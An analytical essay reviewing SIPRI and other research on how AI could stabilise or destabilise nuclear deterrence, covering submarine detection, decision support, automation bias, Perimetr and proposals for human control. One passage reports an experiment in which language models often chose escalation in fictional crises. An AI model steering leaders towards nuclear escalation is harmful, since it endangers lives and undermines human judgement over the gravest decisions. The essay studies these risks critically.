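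AI could also protect nuclear forces and keep them in working order. Software can spot intruders in command networks, robots can guard bases, and long-endurance drones could carry communications if satellites failed. Predictive maintenance, which uses software to detect signs that a part is about to fail, could prevent some malfunctions, and even small ones can be serious. On 3 June 1980, a single faulty computer chip caused American warning systems to report a Soviet attack with a constantly changing number of missiles, and missile and bomber crews went on alert. Protection and maintenance are the most plausibly stabilizing of the five uses, because a state that guards its own command links doesn't make its rival's missiles easier to destroy.

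The third category is more survivable delivery systems. Unmanned submarines and aircraft can stay out longer than crewed ones, which makes them harder to destroy in a first strike. In 2018, a solar-powered Airbus drone flew for 26 days. A government can also recall an unmanned bomber after sending it out, which gives it more time to decide than a missile would. Boulanin and colleagues put hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, in the same category. This is slightly odd, because their main strength is getting past missile defences, and before launch they are as exposed as any other missile.

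Better simulations and wargames could prepare leaders for a crisis. The study's example is SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, about an escalating global conflict. Researchers track how players behave with different weapons, such as low-yield nuclear ones, and hope to learn how countries might react. It is hard to infer leaders' behavior from players' behavior, though, because players don't face the real losses of a war.

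The last of the five is arms control verification, which several organizations were already working on. The organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests wanted to use machine learning to improve its analysis of seismic signals. The Federation of American Scientists had a task force on using AI to analyse trade data and satellite images, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was exploring what public data could reveal about proliferation. Satellite images had become easier to get, so private groups could do work that once required the resources of a major state.

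However, a machine learning model needs many good examples to learn from, and it is not clear what those would be for a secret weapons programme. A state with something to hide could also plant false data. Nobody has a reliable mathematical method for checking that a deep neural network works as intended, so its findings are hard to trust, especially for the accused state. AI therefore looks more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look than for deciding whether a state has cheated.

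### Hunting for submarines

The list of destabilizing uses starts with remote sensing against missile submarines, the most survivable nuclear forces. Some analysts fear that autonomous boats and underwater drones could find, follow and perhaps attack these submarines. These vehicles may be cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers.

Naval warfare experts regard this scenario with "extreme scepticism", according to Boulanin and colleagues, who rely here mainly on a 2016 article by J. Gates. One reason is that light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so searchers depend largely on sound, which the water also weakens and distorts. Better software can pick out a faint signal, but only if it reaches the sensor. The other reason is that a navy has to fit small vehicles with sensors that work well enough and then get them to the right places.

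A rough calculation, which is not SIPRI's, shows how many drones a navy would need to track submarines. If each drone can detect a submarine within a distance r, the navy needs at least A/(πr²) drones to cover a patrol area A all at once. For an area of a million square kilometres, that is about 12,700 drones if r is five kilometres and about 318,000 if r is one kilometre. Watching a strait of width w requires only a line of w/(2r) drones. For a strait 50 kilometres wide, that is five drones with the longer range or 25 with the shorter one.

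Even if submarines remain hard to find in the open ocean, they may be detectable when they leave or return through a narrow channel. Boulanin and colleagues think this could worry China, France, India and Britain, which have few missile submarines and may have to send them along routes that are easy to monitor. If a country has only one submarine on patrol, a rival that finds it has found the whole force at sea. Russia and the United States have less to fear, although their fleets are much smaller than in the Cold War. Chinese experts are particularly interested in the subject because their own submarines are vulnerable and because China could use the same sensors against foreign vessels.

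A submarine detected at a chokepoint could be destroyed later only if a drone followed it into open water, and navies already have procedures for shaking off a pursuer.

SIPRI was still warning in 2025 that autonomy in systems able to attack nuclear forces could threaten second-strike capabilities, and Sethi (2026) puts fears about the survival of those forces first among four destabilizing effects of AI. These fears are not evidence that submarines have become easier to find. The 2020 verdict still seems reasonable, though it may be somewhat dated because it depended on the sensors of the time.

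### Strikes, missile defence and autonomous delivery

AI could also worsen entanglement by making conventional weapons more dangerous to nuclear forces. It could help missiles get through air defences, guide stealthy drones to targets too risky for a pilot, and help hackers disable command systems before a launch. A state that can't match such weapons may build more nuclear ones instead. According to Boulanin and colleagues, Chinese and Russian experts are especially concerned about fast, precise conventional strikes on command systems.

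Missile defence can undermine a state's ability to retaliate, even though it may look harmless. If 20 of a state's missiles survive a first strike, a defence that stops half lets 10 through, while one that stops 90 per cent lets 2 through. Air defences have used software to recognize targets since the 1970s. Progress was slow, partly because engineers had to supply examples of each target against different backgrounds and in different weather. Machine learning could improve these systems considerably.

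AI could also improve area denial, which means using missiles, aircraft and ships to keep an opponent out of a region. An opponent that can't get in with conventional weapons may be tempted to use low-yield nuclear ones. Boulanin and colleagues connect this risk with the low-yield warheads that the United States put on submarines in early 2020. They see the deployment as a response to Russia's alleged plan to end a conflict by escalating it, and possibly also to Chinese area denial. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't clearly link AI to the American decision.

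The last entry is autonomous nuclear delivery. European and North American experts doubted that any Western government would put nuclear weapons on fully autonomous vehicles, and American commanders have repeatedly rejected the idea. Russia's position is less clear, because its leaders have spoken of keeping humans in control but are developing Poseidon, an underwater drone also known as Status-6. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres, a speed of 56 knots and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres.

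At that speed, Poseidon would take about four days to cover its full range. It would have to navigate autonomously, because nobody can operate a vehicle remotely over such distances in deep water. A ballistic missile also flies without human control after launch, but only for about half an hour. Boulanin and colleagues count the ability to recall a vehicle among the advantages of unmanned delivery, but Poseidon may lack it.

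SIPRI's 2020 report suggests that Russia is willing to accept the risks partly because it feels weaker than the United States in conventional weapons and missile defence. North Korea might make a similar choice. The experts thought this would not change the nuclear balance, but that North Korea might lose control of a weapon through a malfunction or hacking.

### The same technology on both lists

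Unmanned submarines and hypersonic weapons appear on both of SIPRI's lists. So does surveillance, listed as early warning on one and remote sensing on the other.

| Technology | How it could stabilize | How it could destabilize |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned submarines | They are hard to find, so more of a nuclear force survives an attack | They may escape human control, and some can hunt the other side's submarines |
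| Hypersonic weapons | They can retaliate in spite of missile defences | They can strike nuclear forces quickly with conventional warheads |
| AI for surveillance | It gives leaders earlier and better warning | It can find the other side's nuclear forces |

The same application can be both stabilizing and destabilizing, because an application is too broad a category to have a single effect on stability. A nuclear-armed hypersonic missile could help China retaliate despite American missile defences. A conventionally armed American hypersonic missile aimed at Chinese launchers would make China less sure that it could retaliate. Saalman adds that a rival may not know which kind of warhead it faces, since China has been vague about whether its DF-ZF hypersonic glider will carry a conventional or a nuclear one.

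In their conclusions, Boulanin and colleagues offer a rough rule in place of the two lists. AI is likely to destabilize a region where it widens the gap between rivals' forces. Where those forces are already roughly equal, AI may be harmless or even stabilizing, because both sides can accept that they are vulnerable.

The rule is more useful than the lists, but it works best with two states. India, for example, is weaker than China and stronger than Pakistan. If it used AI to make its missiles more accurate, it might narrow its gap with China, which would be stabilizing, but widen its gap with Pakistan, which would be destabilizing. The report acknowledges that the calculation becomes more complex with several nuclear powers, but it doesn't explain how to do it.

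### Five reactions from an insecure state

Like Geist and Lohn, Boulanin and colleagues think AI can do harm even before it works, because of how rivals respond. They describe five possible reactions. A state's choice among them depends on its money, technical skill and politics.

A state with enough resources could try to catch up in AI. The main danger is that a state that fears falling behind may rush and lower its safety standards. In nuclear forces, even a small error in a minor system could be disastrous.

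A state that can't keep up with a rival's military technology might invest in nuclear weapons instead. Russian analysts have openly discussed this as a response to the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, an American plan to keep a military lead through new technology. The idea comes from the United States, which relied on tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s to counter the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces.

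States could also change their doctrine. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. One expert at the East Asia workshop argued that better American forces could delay a country's retaliation until it was only a "third strike", too late to be useful. A country in that position might give up its promise and consider striking first.

States might also react by putting nuclear weapons on higher alert, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Russia and the United States can already launch some of theirs within minutes. China, India and Pakistan reportedly store warheads and missiles separately. The study's estimates of how long they would need to launch range from less than a day in one chapter to at least a few days in another. This delay is shrinking as they put missiles on submarines. Some participants thought AI alone was unlikely to make a state raise its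 alert level unless relations were already very bad.

Finally, a state could automate retaliation. Participants thought the nuclear powers generally agreed that it would be morally wrong to give up human control over a launch. But no treaty forbids doing so, and in August 2019 two American experts publicly called on the United States to build an automated nuclear command system that uses machine learning. North Korea might find automated retaliation attractive as a way to deter an attack on its leaders.

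The evidence for these reactions is uneven. Official policy documents show that states are competing in AI, and the Russian debate suggests that some might respond with nuclear weapons. The other three reactions are mostly guesses about what a frightened government would do.

### How a crisis could become nuclear

Participants in Stockholm and New York thought that accidental escalation might begin with a modern version of a Soviet incident. On 26 September 1983, warning computers showed five American missiles on their way. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, couldn't tell whether the warning was real, but he correctly reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. In the modern version, the warning system uses machine learning and is better than the old one, which makes automation bias more likely.

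A Russian expert was not very worried. He said that such incidents happen all the time, and that states with weapons on alert check a warning against several systems before they act. If those systems all use machine learning, they should have different algorithms and training data, or they might all make the same mistake.

Other participants replied that an insecure state might not take such precautions, and they repeatedly mentioned North Korea. Even so, they thought an incident like Petrov's was unlikely in North Korea, India or Pakistan except in a deep crisis. These states reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor nuclear weapons ready to launch.

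Human supervision can fail in other ways. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries twice fired on friendly forces because the operators could not work out what was happening in time.

Inadvertent escalation could start with a drone that the other side misreads. It is hard to tell whether an unmanned vehicle is meant for surveillance or attack, or what kind of warhead it carries, especially under water. One participant imagined a non-nuclear US ally losing control of a surveillance drone and not telling Washington. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect the drone as an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high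 alert, and the United States notices and does the same.

This seemed more plausible between Russia and the United States than in Asia, because the two countries had poor relations and kept nuclear weapons on alert. In February 2019, India and Pakistan carried out airstrikes on each other's territory after a suicide attack killed 40 people in Kashmir. Reportedly, neither country changed the alert status of its nuclear weapons.

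Unmanned vehicles may even make some incidents less dangerous. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, with little damage to relations. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. An American participant expected more clashes short of war, because losing an unmanned vehicle has so few political consequences.

A third party could also try to cause a crisis with deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI. For example, a fake video might show American soldiers killed by chemical weapons in Syria. Intelligence agencies would probably expose it, but it could cause a good deal of tension first. Participants also doubted that a militant group would have the skills and resources for such a campaign. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, since convincing fakes have become much easier to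 make. Some Indian and Pakistani participants worried that a crisis could start if just one government believed the fake.

In the study's first scenario for deliberate escalation, a state attacks because its software predicts that a rival is about to strike. A Russian expert pointed out that such software, like an AI adviser, would lack real examples to learn from. Others found it hard to believe that a government would launch without further evidence. They thought it more credible that a state would use nuclear weapons because its conventional forces were much weaker than its enemy's. In that case, AI would matter only as one of the things that had made the enemy stronger.

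In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* (2020), Saalman calls AI technologies "enablers" and says they are unlikely to trigger nuclear use. This is probably right, but a false prediction of an attack could still help persuade a leader who already expects one to use nuclear weapons, even if no leader would act on the prediction alone.

### Reducing the risks

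Boulanin and colleagues take several technical recommendations from the Cold War. Early-warning systems should stay separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. No state should decide to launch based on a single source. Warning systems should use different sensors and algorithms to check one another, and trained analysts should check the results. Until engineers can reliably test machine learning, states should keep it out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces, especially command and control.

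The authors also want every nuclear power to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their nuclear weapons off high alert. They admit that neither is likely in the current political climate, and some Russian and American participants disagreed with the first proposal.

Smaller steps look more practical. States could publish their policies on military AI, name an official for other governments to contact about it, and announce exercises or seabed surveys that might look threatening. They could also work together on ways to tell friendly underwater vehicles from hostile ones. Either of the last two steps might stop the Murmansk scenario at the beginning.

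Participants generally thought it too early for an arms control treaty on AI. They also doubted that states could limit the development of military AI in general, because it has so many uses and changes so fast. A ban on fully automated nuclear command would be narrower and would leave states free to develop the other kinds of AI they value. But inspectors would have to read the code to verify compliance, and a nuclear power is unlikely to allow that. According to SIPRI, states could do without verification, as they did in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972.

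States could also agree to keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas, or limit how long they operate. Like Geist and Lohn's idea of keeping weapons away from mobile launchers, these limits would be easier to verify than a limit on software. They could protect the chokepoints that small submarine fleets depend on, but would be hard to enforce under water.

The authors also propose an obligation to keep meaningful human control over any decision to launch nuclear weapons. States generally accept the principle, but according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, they have not agreed on how to define it or put it into practice.

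## SIPRI's later work on AI outside nuclear weapon systems

After the 2020 study, the next title on nuclear weapons in SIPRI's list of its AI publications dates from September 2024. The researchers who then took up the subject soon moved from AI in nuclear forces to military AI that has no direct connection to nuclear weapons but could still lead a government to use them.

The first of the new papers was still about nuclear forces. Chernavskikh (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, found that all nine nuclear-armed states were interested in advanced AI for their militaries, and that machine learning was already in use in Gaza and Ukraine. But he thought several obstacles could slow AI's spread into nuclear forces: the software is unreliable and vulnerable to cyberattack, good data is scarce, and some states lack the hardware or the industrial and technical base.

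According to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), states that see themselves at a strategic disadvantage may accept the risks despite these obstacles. AI will probably spread faster in conventional forces than in nuclear ones, because conventional forces have far more data for it to learn from and can survive more mistakes.

In SIPRI's June 2025 paper on escalation risk, Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine AI outside nuclear weapon systems, excluding nuclear command systems and delivery vehicles such as Poseidon. They start from entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also have a conventional role against ships, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. A state might also use AI in a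 cyberattack on satellites that serve both kinds of forces. Wan's *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to wars that combine land, sea, air, space, cyber and information operations.

### Less time to decide

Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI in conventional forces could cause a nuclear miscalculation even if people still make every nuclear decision. In a conventional war, both sides might use software to find targets and coordinate their responses, so each strike would follow the last more quickly. If one strike hit a radar that also serves nuclear forces, the victim's leaders would have less time to work out whether the attacker meant to disarm them. If they guessed wrong, they might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

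The closest real case comes from SIPRI's October 2025 report on governance, by Fei Su and colleagues. In its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

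If the adviser's account is right, the case shows that a conventional strike can force a nuclear judgement within seconds. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the missile's speed and the short distance would have left Pakistan just as little time if the BrahMos had used no AI. AI may matter more to what happens next, because Pakistan now has a strong incentive to automate part of its response.

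AI can also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner, so its net effect depends on whether it improves their sensors or the enemy's weapons more.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the danger to be greatest for states that can launch on warning, such as Russia and the United States. France has no such policy, and China and India store their warheads separately, which adds a delay, but that delay may offer less protection than it seems to. The October report quotes Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, who put his country's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes". India has begun to keep its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews fit the warheads in advance.

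In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a launch alone, while China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend several layers of human authorization, since each gives someone a chance to catch an error. But each layer takes time, and a state that fears losing its missiles may think it can't wait.

### Advice that leaders can't check

Chernavskikh and Palayer pay most attention to decision-support systems, which they divide by function. Descriptive systems organize information, predictive ones estimate what will happen, and prescriptive ones recommend what to do.

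Even a descriptive system can push a leader towards escalation, because screen layout and word choice affect how people interpret a situation. A commander who sees "unusual missile activity" may react differently from one who sees "missile exercise, larger than last year".

Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. It is much worse at inferring what a rival government intends, and deterrence depends heavily on intentions. Nuclear attacks are also so rare that even an accurate system can produce mostly false warnings. For example, a system might recognize 99 per cent of real preparations for a nuclear attack and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of other crises. If one crisis in 1,000 involves real preparations, the system will produce about ten false warnings for every true one. A leader who knows only that the software is "99 per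 cent accurate" may not realize that any given warning has about a 9 per cent chance of being right.

Nobody can see why a prescriptive system made its recommendation, and it may have missed context that a human adviser would have mentioned. Chernavskikh and Palayer think this can bias a leader towards acting. But their argument holds only if the software also tends to recommend escalation, since an opaque system that recommended patience would bias leaders towards waiting.

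The SIPRI paper bases its claim about a bias towards action on a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose escalation in fictional crises. It suggests that the cause might be biased training data or the absence of moral restraints such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that the models are too opaque for anyone to know. The claim therefore depends largely on whether the results of such experiments apply to the systems that militaries will actually use.

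SIPRI's papers from 2024 to 2026 discuss language models only briefly, as one kind of decision support, and rely on other people's experiments. None treats them as a separate category with its own effect on stability. Two points are specific to language models. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that a system people can talk to in ordinary language may seem more capable than it is. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, adds that training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate.

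Chernavskikh and Palayer also argue that AI cannot, at least for now, exercise doubt as Stanislav Petrov did. This is too sweeping, because software can assign low confidence to its own answer. But Petrov drew on knowledge beyond the warning data, which a system trained only to classify launches would not do.

The paper's most useful idea is that decision support can weaken human judgement even when a human still makes the decision. Intelligence analysts use AI to select reports, staff officers use it to summarize them, and a president reads the result. The president has full authority over the decision but may have little independent information to base it on. Even people who understand the software perfectly may be unable to check its output in the time available.

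### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

The third mechanism involves autonomous or AI-assisted conventional weapons with counterforce potential. If these weapons can find and hit a rival's launchers or command posts, the rival has an incentive to fire early. The state with the new weapons may also attack nuclear targets it would once have left alone.

Ukraine has used drones with AI guidance to attack Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radars. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on air and space attacks, explicitly including drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer see this as an example of a state widening its conditions for nuclear use in response to new conventional threats. That reading is plausible, but Russia was worried about drones in general, so the doctrine is poor evidence of how much AI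 contributed. Russia didn't respond to the attacks with nuclear weapons, so strikes on nuclear-related targets don't automatically lead to nuclear war.

Bombers on an airfield and fixed radars are also much easier to hit than submarines at sea. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive even AI-assisted attack in the near term. They worry more about India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose forces are smaller and less varied. They also think China is building up its nuclear forces partly because it fears American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous.

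Such fears exist even in the United States, the country with the least reason to worry. The October report describes a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing and advanced sensors threatened American missile submarines. The paper proposed road-mobile missiles as a possible supplement. This is a strange remedy, since Geist and Lohn feared that AI might expose mobile launchers. The proposal shows how a capability that doesn't yet exist can become an argument for new nuclear weapons.

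### Old risks made worse

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether military AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation. They leave the question open and call for research on particular crisis scenarios. But most of their evidence suggests that AI worsens existing risks. Entanglement, automation bias and threats to retaliatory forces are older than modern AI, and they repeatedly write that AI would "amplify" or "exacerbate" them. The best candidate for something new is software that shapes a leader's information at every stage, but they offer no case in which this has happened.

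SIPRI's researchers have held much the same view of retaliatory forces since 2020, that large, varied arsenals are fairly safe and small ones are more vulnerable. They had already written about conventional strikes on nuclear forces in 2020, so their later focus on AI outside nuclear weapon systems is partly a change of emphasis.

In 2020, decision support mattered mainly in the scenario of a falsely predicted attack, which some participants found hard to believe. It is much more important in SIPRI's later papers, which describe a more believable danger in which AI advice influences many smaller decisions before anyone considers using nuclear weapons.

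One of the 2020 scenarios has partly come true: deepfakes spread during the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, though neither country used nuclear weapons.

SIPRI's later work gives the stabilizing uses less space than the 2020 lists did, but Su and colleagues still see a role for AI in keeping nuclear stockpiles safe and detecting illicit nuclear activity. The gloomier tone is partly due to the June paper's narrow focus on escalation risk, so it doesn't show that SIPRI reassessed the benefits and found them smaller.

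### What "human control" covers

Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues found that these promises leave the most important details undefined.

In 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include early warning, intelligence analysis and the choice of targets. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 mentioned only the decision itself. A leader who approved a launch on the advice of software that nobody had checked would comply with the 2024 statement, but perhaps not with the 2022 promise.

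The table combines the October report with Saalman's 2026 survey. The last column covers the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document on responsible military AI that more than 60 countries endorsed in 2024. The Blueprint includes a provision on human control over nuclear use.

| State | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous or conventional weapons | Endorsed the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions (2022) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes |
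| Britain | Joint promise of 2022 | Human involvement depends on the weapon and context | Yes |
| France | Joint promise of 2022 | Human chain of command and responsibility | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | No |
| Russia | No clear official position | Rejects debate about degrees of human involvement | No |
| India | No clear official position | Human judgement and oversight are essential | No |
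| Pakistan | Human control, through the Blueprint | Restrictions and national oversight | Yes |

The United States distinguishes between control and judgement because usually nobody supervises a guided weapon between launch and impact, which would make a promise of constant control impossible to keep. American officials require "judgement" for conventional weapons but keep the stricter language for nuclear ones. Saalman points out that this complicates rules for platforms that can carry either. An American commander may treat an aircraft's mission as conventional and apply the looser standard, while an opponent watching the aircraft can't tell which standard applies.

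Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. They told other governments in private that promising such control might legitimize human decisions to use the weapons. The United States dropped the promise from its 2023 declaration on military AI before opening the declaration to other countries.

Nuclear-armed states have good reasons to favor a vague promise to keep a human in the loop. SIPRI's March 2025 paper explains that this measure mainly addresses inadvertent use and doesn't require fundamental changes in weapons or strategy.

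### What the 2026 survey adds

Saalman's survey compares official statements by China, India and the United States with technical, media and industry reports about their weapons. It shows that the official positions are unstable. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control reverted to human control of "relevant weapons systems", whereas Xi had singled out nuclear weapons a year earlier. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it was unclear whether the 2022 promise still held, though nobody had explicitly withdrawn it. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI doesn't contain the word "nuclear".

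The information about weapons is more detailed but uneven. Saalman reports that India uses AI in producing its Agni and Prithvi missiles, and that American crews use it to help maintain B-52 bombers. She found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II missile. Some other entries describe only possible uses. Her summary includes China's DF-26 missile among systems with AI-enabled functions, but in the detailed account she writes only that pattern recognition "would" improve its ability to hit moving ships. The survey is therefore a good guide to where AI might matter, but less certain about what is already in service.

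Saalman suggests that governments start talks by discussing functions such as guidance, early warning and maintenance, instead of arguing about "meaningful control" in general. This seems sensible because two states can compare how they use software in early warning even if they never agree on a definition of the term.

### Rules for weapons and rules for behavior

The March paper proposes governance on two levels. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the command or delivery systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each. National rules could cover related conventional systems, such as missile defences and underwater sensors.

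Verification is again the main difficulty. Even an inspector who knew that a system contained AI might not be able to tell how much the AI had influenced a decision. The paper recommends starting with measures that don't require inspection, such as common testing standards among allies and exchanges of information about how models performed.

In October, Su and colleagues proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. This may be one of the easier steps, because no state is thought to operate one. But a ban limited to nuclear weapons would do little about the mechanisms in the June paper, which involve conventional weapons and advice. They suggest the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads. That would close a loophole but require states to give up much more.

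The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks could interrupt a dangerous sequence inside a command system, but they wouldn't stop a person from acting on bad advice.

Rules about behavior fit the conventional risks better. Su and colleagues would model them on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. New rules could set procedures for provocative activities such as using AI to track submarines, which Australia, Britain and the United States arranged to test in December 2023.

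Su and colleagues also recommend hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. A telephone call would not help much in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had in May 2025. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on which targets near nuclear command centres they would not attack.

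## Horowitz and Scharre on automation in nuclear forces

SIPRI's researchers mostly ask how a given use of AI would affect the balance between rivals. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also ask why some nuclear powers would automate more than others. They argue that a state will accept riskier automation if it fears it couldn't retaliate after an enemy's first strike. Scharre has since written about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Horowitz about how far people trust machines.

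The 2019 paper is mainly about older software that follows if-then rules written by engineers, which airliners, nuclear power plants and nuclear forces have used for decades. The authors thought machine learning was still too easy to fool for nuclear operations, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late. Much of their evidence therefore comes from autopilots and air defence batteries. That evidence applies to newer AI only if people treat it much as they treat the older systems.

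### Where automation enters

Early-warning systems already use automation to alert operators to possible missile launches, and command systems use it to shorten the time between an order and a launch. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but each could reportedly retarget its whole arsenal in ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues think this speed made leaders more comfortable with aiming the missiles elsewhere. However, Russian missiles reportedly return to their American targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a nuclear war.

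Automation can also influence nuclear decisions through programs that advise leaders. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show when Soviet leaders needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched the leadership's existing belief that Washington wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and VRYAN's assessments then seemed to confirm it. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust numerical assessments. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack.

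VRYAN could do harm even when it worked correctly, because biased reports could make its output misleading. But it is hard to say how much it added to the Soviet leaders' fear, since they were already afraid when they commissioned the program.

Drones could also carry nuclear weapons, and could patrol for longer than a bomber crew. Unlike launching a missile, sending out a drone that can return is not a decision to attack. While the drone is on patrol, control of its weapon depends on a communications link and onboard software. In 2011, an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran. In 2017, a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it.

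Russia's underwater drone Poseidon poses a different problem because it is slow. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, or about 52 hours at the 56 knots that SIPRI reported. If Russia couldn't recall it, Russia and the United States would have to negotiate an end to the war with a nuclear weapon already on its way to an American city.

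Horowitz and colleagues are less worried that automated conventional forces will find and destroy nuclear ones. To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to detect it, identify it, fix its position and get a weapon to it before it slips away. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure, not theirs), the navy would have a 66 per cent chance of destroying one submarine and a 19 per cent chance of destroying all four in a small fleet. They are also less concerned than SIPRI about narrow channels. In their view, only British and Chinese submarines have to pass through them to reach their main targets, and China can hit the same targets with mobile missiles on land. The reassurance about China depends on those mobile missiles being safe.

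Horowitz and Scharre worry more about the pace of conventional war. A government that expects to lose within hours might delegate launch authority to commanders in the field or adopt a plan to strike first. A third country could also hack one side's autonomous weapons during a war and use them to attack something the other side values highly. On the other hand, much military AI comes from commercial technology, which spreads quickly, so weaker states might be able to defend themselves better without nuclear weapons and rely on them less.

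### Brittle machines and trusting people

Automated systems are often "brittle", meaning they work well in the conditions their designers expected and fail badly outside them. In 2007, a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. A nuclear crisis is likely to involve many conditions nobody planned for.

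A person monitoring an automated system is supposed to catch its failures, but automation bias makes this less likely. In flight-simulation experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed problems when the aid gave no warning, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

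Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should report only what they have measured. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, the screen showed "missile strike" when the satellite had detected a flash. Showing "flash" instead is meant to make an officer think about what caused it, though this takes time that the officer may not have.

People can also trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm perform better, and that they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Designers of nuclear warning systems therefore cannot assume that operators will consistently trust them too much or consistently trust them too little.

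### Why an insecure state accepts more automation

The political scientist Scott Sagan describes an "always-never dilemma" in nuclear forces. The weapons must always be ready for use on short notice, but must never be launched by accident or without authority. Sagan thinks achieving both is effectively impossible. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's confidence in its second strike affects which of the two failures it fears more.

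A calculation that is not from their paper shows why. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, M the state's loss from waiting if it is real, and F the loss from launching if it is false. Launching looks better than waiting only when p is greater than F/(F + M). A state whose submarines would survive the attack loses relatively little by waiting. If F is nine times M, it should wait unless it is more than 90 per cent sure the warning is real. A state that would lose its whole arsenal might consider M as large as F, in which case launching looks better once it is more than 50 per cent sure. Stanislav Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack in 1983 at about even, which is close to that second threshold.

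The same reasoning applies to the decision to buy a system. Faster warning, automatic retargeting and unmanned bombers all make a state more likely to be able to retaliate, but they also add ways for something to go wrong. The United States is confident in its submarines, so it has little reason to accept that added risk. Russia and North Korea may be more willing to accept it.

### What is known about Perimetr

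Horowitz and Scharre's main example of how far an insecure state might go in automating its nuclear forces is Perimetr, the Soviet system that passes launch authority to officers if the leadership is dead. Former Soviet officers have described how it was meant to work. Someone would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, pressure and ground shocks of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set time (accounts range from about 15 minutes to an hour), launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to missiles in their silos.

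In this version, the final decision still belongs to people, but they are relatively junior and alone in a bunker, and a machine has just indicated that their government is gone. They are formally "in the loop" but have almost no way to check whether the machine is right.

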